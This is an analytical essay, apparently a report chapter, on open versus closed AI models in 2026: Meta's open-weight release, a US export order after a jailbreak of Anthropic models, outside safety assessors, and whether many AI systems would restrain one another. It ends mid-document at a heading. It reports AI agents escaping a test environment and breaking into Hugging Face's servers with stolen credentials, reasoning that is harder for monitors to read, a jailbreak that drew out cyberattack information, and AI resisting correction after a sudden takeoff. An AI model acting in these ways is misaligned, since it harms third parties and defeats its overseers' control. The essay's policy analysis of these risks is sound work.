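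Meta didn't publish the weights of every model. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2 (Constantin 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it introduced Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Days later, on 15 October, Meta released the open-weight model Muse Spark Open.

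The new open model came from Muse Spark 1.2 and shared its base model with 1.3, Meta's newer closed version, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta. Version 1.3 therefore differed from the open model in its later training. By publishing the open model, Meta released much of the work behind 1.3, but it still kept 1.3 itself and Muse Wonder closed.

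#### What it takes to run

Meta demonstrated Muse Spark Open on two linked Apple Mac Studio computers with M5 Ultra chips and up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Storing a weight at the usual 16 bits takes two bytes, so the model's 816 billion parameters would need

816 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1,630 gigabytes

which is more than the two machines have. Rounding each weight to 8 bits brings this down to 816 gigabytes, which fits. The rounding may make the model slightly worse.

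Speed depends on how fast the chip can read the weights active for each token. At 8 bits, the 42 billion active weights take 42 gigabytes, and each machine reads about 1,200 gigabytes a second. Output can't exceed about 29 tokens a second if the two machines work on each token in turn, or about twice that if they work on it at the same time. This is fast enough for a programmer working alone but far too slow for a company with thousands of customers. Meta therefore has almost no oversight of home use, while anyone offering the model to the public needs a data centre or a hosting company and is easier to find.

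#### The licence

Meta says its Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free of charge. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months, while developers who adapt the model or include it in their own software pay nothing. It also reports that products built on the model must carry a label saying so, and that the licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

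Lambert's review, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), gives a different threshold of $20 million a month. A hosting company with revenue of $100 million a year would therefore need an agreement according to Riley, but not according to Lambert. Riley's account is more detailed and distinguishes selling access to the model from building it into a product.

Lambert objects more to the licence's complexity than to the fee. The terms also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it, so it is unclear whether a company can safely train another model on those outputs. He points out that no court has tested the licence and that almost nobody obeyed earlier requirements to display a label. He expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. If he is right, the ban on military use will deter a cautious defence contractor more than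 an army that intends to hide its use of the model.

#### The safety testing

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the model would have to work without the guardrails of Meta's services. Meta reported strong safeguards in the categories it measured and said the model met the release thresholds in the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, its policy for the most severe risks. It published detailed results with the model but said a full evaluation report would come later. This order might matter little for a hosted model, since Meta could pause access if readers found a flaw in the report. But Meta cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so outside criticism of the tests is most useful before release.

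The documentation that Lambert quotes recommends running the model within a larger system with additional guardrails, and responsible developers will probably do so. Meta also supports TorchTitan, free software that anyone can use to train the model further. The release therefore helps a hospital adapt the model to its records, but it also helps other people change the model's behaviour in ways Meta wouldn't approve of.

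Meta's release may still have added little danger, because stronger open-weight models from China were already available for some tasks. Riley reports that Kimi K3 scored 85 on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. Anyone who only wanted the best downloadable model for programming gained nothing from Meta's release. This argument is weaker when a company releases a model that is ahead of the other open ones.

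European law may have given Meta a small reason to open the weights. The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation requirements, but Constantin notes that the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, which are likely to include the most capable ones. Muse Spark Open's restrictions on use might also make it ineligible.

### The American order against Fable and Mythos

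In June 2026, the Trump administration showed that it could overrule Anthropic's choice of who uses its Claude models. Anthropic keeps the models' weights, so by the table above it should have been able to choose their users. It had released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June and offered Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions, only to selected organisations.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reported that, by several accounts, it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

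The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it did not prohibit use by Americans. Anthropic still switched off both models for everyone that day because it couldn't enforce a nationality rule on a service that all its customers shared. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

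The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

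Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish evidence that would settle the dispute. But Anthropic's account is consistent with how hard it is to separate attack from defence in computer security. A filter that blocked every request to find and repair flaws would make Fable useless to many people who protect software. Anthropic also argued that no company could promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to every company would therefore stop nearly all new releases.

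The government ended the block in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic added filters that sent some security questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Some users then complained that Fable had become worse at ordinary programming and refused basic questions about biology.

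Hosted access made both the shutdown and the repair possible. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the directive three days later could have stopped the company from distributing more copies, but it could not have stopped existing copies from running on machines abroad. Whether that outcome would have been better depends largely on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Hosted access would also have let the government keep the models off for much longer, or demand changes for worse reasons.

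### The Pentagon ruling and the rule on remote chips

A separate dispute concerned the control Anthropic still had over Claude. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using the company's products.

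On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

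The court's concern is reasonable from a customer's point of view, because a supplier able to correct a model's faults and refuse dangerous requests could also change how the model behaves or refuse a lawful order. Yet in June the government had complained that Anthropic's safeguards were too easy to bypass. The Commerce Department wanted the company to control its users more tightly, but the Pentagon did not want those controls applied to its own use.

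An open-weight model or a private copy of a closed one would solve part of the Pentagon's problem, because the military could run it on its own computers and decide when to change it. But the developer would still have influenced the model through its training, and the military might not be able to detect a hidden flaw. Muse Spark Open would also raise a legal difficulty, because its licence forbids military use and the Pentagon is much easier to identify than an anonymous downloader.

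Governments can also control the computers on which people train and run models. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a government licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost such access completely.

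This rule affects open-weight models too. A Chinese company can download Muse Spark Open and run it on a few machines, but it needs far more computing power to adapt the model extensively or serve millions of customers. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely people use a released model and delay its successors, but they don't stop one person from running it on two Mac Studios. Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considers that a good outcome. Four months earlier, another part of the American government had tried to deny all foreigners access to Fable.

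### Arguments that this control is worse than open release

Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, objected to the June order within a week. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he compared the order to banning the printing press and called the American restrictions a tool of power. He accepted limits for safety but not attempts to block the spread of knowledge. He considers it a fundamental flaw that the leading American models are closed, whereas many Chinese ones have open weights that developers can build on.

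LeCun has long held this opinion, but he also has a commercial interest in it, because his new company favours open source. The comparison with printing is imperfect, because a book can explain how to break into a computer, but a capable model can write the program and correct it when it fails. His point about dependence is stronger. Every foreign business that had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model on the same evening, without having done anything wrong, and so did American businesses that the order didn't cover.

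The block also cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had offered an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to companies that run critical infrastructure so they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems. If such companies had held their own copies of Mythos 5, they could have continued this work through June. But more copies would also have made theft more likely, which is a strong reason to prefer a few contracts with careful organisations to a public download.

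*Fable's Return and Fallout* objects instead that when the United States restricts its best models, other countries have a reason to build their own or buy from less restrictive suppliers, which would reduce Washington's influence. The article also warns that government review could favour a few large companies, and calls for a predictable process with published standards. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers prompted the order.

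Anthropic's own complaint was narrower. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Such a process would address much of the objection to sudden and unexplained orders. It would not satisfy foreign customers, who would still depend on decisions made in the United States, where they have no vote.

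That customer can keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute, though it will be some months behind the best closed models and need its own safeguards. Lambert already sees countless businesses looking to own the AI they depend on. Meta's release gave them an American option, but the US government could still stop Meta from publishing the weights of its next model.

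## What secrecy keeps from outside scrutiny

A company that hosts its models can monitor how customers use them, but customers and the public see little of what happens inside the company. Advocates of openness think this imbalance makes AI more dangerous. When a company publishes its evidence, outsiders can check its claims, repeat its experiments and warn people about problems it missed or chose not to disclose.

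Outside review can show where a company's evidence falls short. In May 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things. To see why sample size matters, suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and all of them say no. If 14 percent of the whole research staff would have said yes, a sample of 20 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the survey can't rule out a sizeable minority who disagree.

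Repeating a company's experiments is harder. Few outsiders can afford a frontier training run, and an open-weight release gives them only the finished model. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also points out that some risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. It has an interest here, because it wants evaluators to work inside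 the companies and has since become such an evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

### Why safety findings are hard to separate from trade secrets

The information a company might disclose includes methods that make models stronger, methods that make them safer, and facts about risks and incidents. Rivals can use the methods for stronger models directly to catch up. Safety methods do more good if every company adopts them, so a company has less reason to keep them to itself. News of an incident may embarrass the company but seldom helps anyone build a better model. Anthropic's policy of publishing safety research and holding back findings about capabilities depends on telling these kinds of information apart.

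Safety research and capabilities research overlap a good deal in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces harmful answers and also makes a model much better at following instructions, which customers will pay for. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, is helping OpenAI to monitor training runs for unwanted behaviour and to debug them. A tool for diagnosing problems in training runs could make the next model both safer and more capable.

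Explaining a safety risk can mean revealing a trade secret. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and safety researchers read this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Noovo Info's *Licenciés par OpenAI, trois chercheurs l’appellent à ne pas créer d’IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Rivals learn little from that admission. An explanation of the cause would be far more useful to other safety researchers, but it would probably reveal how OpenAI trained the model.

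### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of passing on sensitive information, notably to an outside evaluation group, without following its procedures. On 9 October it said that an investigation had found they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

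Korbak said he was told he had been fired for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

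The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety oversight groups, urging the company not to develop AI whose reasoning people cannot read and to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. According to Noovo Info, a research leader at OpenAI replied in an internal memo that he entirely agreed with their recommendations and that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An employee can break a document-handling rule while doing the safety work they were hired to do, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was. The researchers can't easily clear their names, because publishing the messages might disclose the material in dispute.

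The dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking openly even if OpenAI was right about the breach. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong have good reason to tell outside evaluators less than the rules allow.

### Staff at Google DeepMind and elsewhere

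Google DeepMind's staff objected to a different restriction. Many of them had signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company even after they leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which summarises a Washington Post report of 3 November 2026, calls the clause a non-disclosure agreement, but a non-disclosure agreement protects particular secrets, whereas a non-disparagement clause could cover an opinion based entirely on public facts. Removing the clause would let a researcher call a product reckless, but would not by itself let them reveal the results of an internal test.

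Employees petitioned managers to remove the clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and some compared it with George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Post that people often found out about harms only because staff spoke out. Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees. The company has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones.

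Google's reply makes the old clauses hard to defend, because if the company won't enforce them, it loses nothing by releasing people from them in writing. Until it does, former employees have to weigh a spokesperson's assurance against a signed contract, and cautious ones will stay quiet.

Some researchers have enough influence to speak out despite company secrecy. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives and shaping policy at OpenAI and other leading companies. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed a petition called "pacing the frontier". When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

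OpenAI staff said they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The staff may be claiming too much credit, since OpenAI told Axios that its positions followed from what it saw in its own technology, and public opinion was turning against AI at the same time.

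Curi attributes the researchers' leverage to their scarcity, since some of their pay packages had reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The same scarcity once helped researchers bargain for the right to publish. But scarcity protects only people the company would struggle to replace, which may not include a junior employee who sees something alarming.

### Assessors inside the companies

Companies have begun to offer a compromise in which a few outsiders see confidential material and publish only their findings. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

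In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, as its first assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI had already said it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

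The terms vary between assessors. Those in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), METR's account of its work at Anthropic, and the announcements quoted in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it sees | What limits its reports |
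|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use; about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say so and say whether its findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models at several stages of training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
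| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, their raw reasoning, and selected safety tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
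| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | It will publish findings as the work goes on, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. He also thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there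 were no standards yet for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

The rule on unapproved employees seems the most damaging because it stops them from raising concerns privately. Six weeks before announcing the programme, OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, by his account over his contact with an outside evaluator. Employees who remember that are unlikely to approach Apollo's team knowing that OpenAI will hear about it. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

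The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also matters because Apollo argues for working inside companies partly because of the risks from models that outsiders can't use. Transluce can still report a problem with an internal-only model in full to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on it, but the public might not learn of it.

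### METR's report on Anthropic

The first big test of access without full publication was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose AI does most of the work of building better AI might improve its models faster than anyone could make them safe. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

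METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

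Readers could see these figures, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions matter more, because other experts are most useful when evidence is ambiguous and they might notice an explanation that METR overlooked. Instead they have to rely on METR's judgement, including on whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took from the report that nothing METR observed would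 stop progress from speeding up further, but he couldn't check that against the redacted evidence.

METR told the public something that Anthropic had not. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR used the private figures to check one of the company's leading indicators and got an acceleration of 1.97.

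That is only 1.5 percent short of 2, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The public sentence may have been accurate as a best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

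On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing suggests that METR's work may have played a part, but Anthropic had its own data and would have had to decide eventually.

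### The companies' case for confidentiality

Anthropic justifies the redactions partly on safety grounds, since publishing evidence that shows how to speed up AI research could help a less careful company do the same. But that argument would also justify hiding almost anything of commercial value, and readers can't tell whether safety or commercial interest prevailed. An outsider who has read both versions can help them judge. In March METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. Readers still didn't see the missing passages, but they no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's word that the redactions were justified.

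OpenAI's wish for time to fix problems before publication also has some merit. If an assessor finds a way to switch off a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately would help attackers, much as publishing the withheld cryptographic methods would have. But when models change quickly, delayed findings may appear after the company has replaced the model they describe. If the pace of progress really has doubled, a six-month delay covers as much progress as a year did before. A fixed deadline would limit the delay, with extensions only for flaws that someone could exploit.

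Companies could also cite the risk of leaks, which is a weak reason to keep a few assessors out. In a hypothetical company where 500 employees know a secret and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 39.4 percent. Adding six equally careful assessors raises it to 39.7 percent. Staff may also write less frankly if they know that outsiders will read their messages. That is a fair reason to restrict access to Slack, but not to require employees to get approval before speaking to an assessor.

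Confidentiality is therefore easiest to justify for the details of training methods and for flaws the company is still repairing. It is much harder to justify keeping secret that an incident happened or how uncertain a company is about its own risk estimates. Anthropic could have published how uncertain it was in August without telling rivals how it had achieved the acceleration.

### What companies disclose and what the law requires

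Companies differ widely in how much they disclose voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model could do, and how people used it after release. A company earned a point for each indicator it satisfied. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't measure only a change in behaviour. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the large companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum came in the middle.

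Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the less transparent companies, although all three had released open-weight models. The index gives credit for disclosing information without establishing whether it is true, so Anthropic's August sentence about a factor of 2 might have earned a point.

California set a legal minimum for disclosure with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent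 danger of death or serious injury. Incidents are defined largely by physical harm or by a model deceiving its developer in a seriously dangerous way, so it is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documentation that regulators can request. For models that pose systemic risks, developers must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Most of this information goes to officials, who can demand far more than the public can but must keep much of it confidential.

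California's law also forbids companies to punish staff who work on safety incidents for reporting a serious catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. This protects a worried researcher even if they would be easy to replace. But the law doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so a researcher who took the same concern to them would have to look for protection elsewhere.

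## Whether many AI systems would restrain one another

Outside assessors, regulators and worried employees can restrain an AI company only if they find out what it is doing. Some advocates of openness would rather rely on other AI systems. They argue that if many people have powerful AI, anyone who misuses it or loses control of it will meet resistance from everyone else's AI. Publishing methods and releasing weights both give more people access to AI, so this is an argument for openness separate from recruitment.

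### The founders' case for many systems

Sam Altman held this view before OpenAI existed. On 24 June 2015 he proposed to Elon Musk a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In the same email, however, he suggested fairly centralized control. A foundation would own the technology, and five people (Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself) would decide how to use it where the right use wasn't obvious.

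Musk and Altman made the argument publicly that December in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander quoted at length in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk said the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and that "probably many is good". Levy asked whether giving AI away would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of one AI that was a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

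The founders later applied the same reasoning to one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the company structure under negotiation gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Their email, in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, described avoiding an "AGI dictatorship" as part of OpenAI's goal. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis might create such a dictatorship at DeepMind, but thought it a bad idea to set up a company that would let Musk create one instead. Musk had responded to his fear of DeepMind by helping to start OpenAI, and by 2023 he was setting up another company, xAI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as not wanting "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI".

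Yann LeCun compares AI assistants with newspapers. In a June 2026 speech reported by TechCentral.ie, he said that assistants develop in different cultural and social settings and that none can truly speak the truth. He is one of the people behind Project Tapestry, which aims to combine the views of different assistants, much as a plural press gives a more balanced picture of events. This is a good argument for variety in what people read, but harmful actions can be harder to correct than false stories. A newspaper can correct a rival's story the next day, by which time an AI that breaks into a hospital's computers may already have done its damage.

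### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg made the case at much greater length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on superintelligence (AI that is more capable than people) dated 10 August 2026. He argues that engineers could not perfect one such system on everybody's behalf, because people disagree about what matters and any single system would have to put some people's values above others'. He concludes that there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". He would rather have people and institutions with competing interests check each other, as they do in a democracy, and he wants several frontier companies whose models have different values. He thinks the most dangerous course is for companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

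He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Similarly, he says one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but widespread access would let everyone repair their systems.

The example of the lawyers works because a court has a judge and gives each side time to answer the other. Computer security has no judge, and a defender has to close every gap while an attacker needs only one. Still, there is some evidence that other systems can help. Zuckerberg mentions that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch its weaknesses after OpenAI's runaway agents broke into its servers. AI from other developers helped repair the damage, but it hadn't prevented the break-in.

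For biological weapons, Zuckerberg relies very little on AI systems restraining one another. He would instead limit the physical production and distribution of harmful materials and speed up the approval of new cures. He points out that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem. He says society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, but that may be too late if the first example is an epidemic.

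He also wants the police and the military to have more computing power than criminals, and in some cases more advanced models. This is sensible, but his balance of power then depends on government having an advantage over individuals in security, while elsewhere in the essay he wants the balance to favour individuals.

### Alexander's reply and its two conditions

Alexander answered the 2015 interview with a parable. In it, well-meaning people in the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a version that anyone can build from Model T parts and send the instructions to every household. Nobody can now monopolise the bomb, but within a week someone builds one incorrectly and blows up half the world.

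Alexander thought that Altman and Levy had skipped a step by asking who would use a superintelligent AI before asking whether anyone could control it. If anyone could control the first one, even Dr. Evil, Alexander would "cry tears of joy and declare victory". He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good hopes that the best researchers will join him and give him a lead. But if he publishes what he has learned, Dr. Amoral can download it and build the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

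This reply depends on two conditions. One is a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden jump in ability. Alexander's example was an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved mathematical problem, and started building a ring around the sun. Other people's AIs would have no time to respond. He thought this possible partly because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to human ancestors with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He also suggested that once researchers had found the basic principles, greater intelligence might need little more than a bigger computer.

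The other condition is that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Programs do what their programmers tell them, which may differ from what the programmers meant. When Google Maps sends a driver towards a cliff, Google corrects the error. An AI more powerful than its makers might resist correction, and tests on a version about as intelligent as a cow might not reveal how a much stronger version would behave.

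Alexander agreed that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, many people will have roughly equal systems and OpenAI's approach makes sense. But if AI could quickly become stronger than the American military while still obeying its owner, he thought Dr. Evil would be a real danger and researchers shouldn't give him their work. If AI improved slowly but was hard to control, other systems would have time to act, though people couldn't be sure those systems would do what they wanted. Whether many systems can restrain one another therefore depends more on how fast AI improves than on how hard it is to control.

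Bill Hibbard, who was petitioning for transparency in AI, disputed the point about speed in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointing to the amount of computing the first human-level AI would require. If it needs a huge data centre, the instructions alone are much less useful to Dr. Amoral than plans for a bomb made of car parts. In January 2016, Sutskever likewise worried about someone with a great deal of hardware. Open weights weaken this defence, since even a model as large as Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers.

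So far AI has advanced quickly without a jump like Alexander's. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, so no company has publicly pulled far ahead of everyone else. However, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, makes a sudden lead more plausible. The condition about control already looks closer to being true. Agents from OpenAI, one of the richest and most experienced developers in the world, broke into Hugging Face without the company intending it.

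### Ten systems

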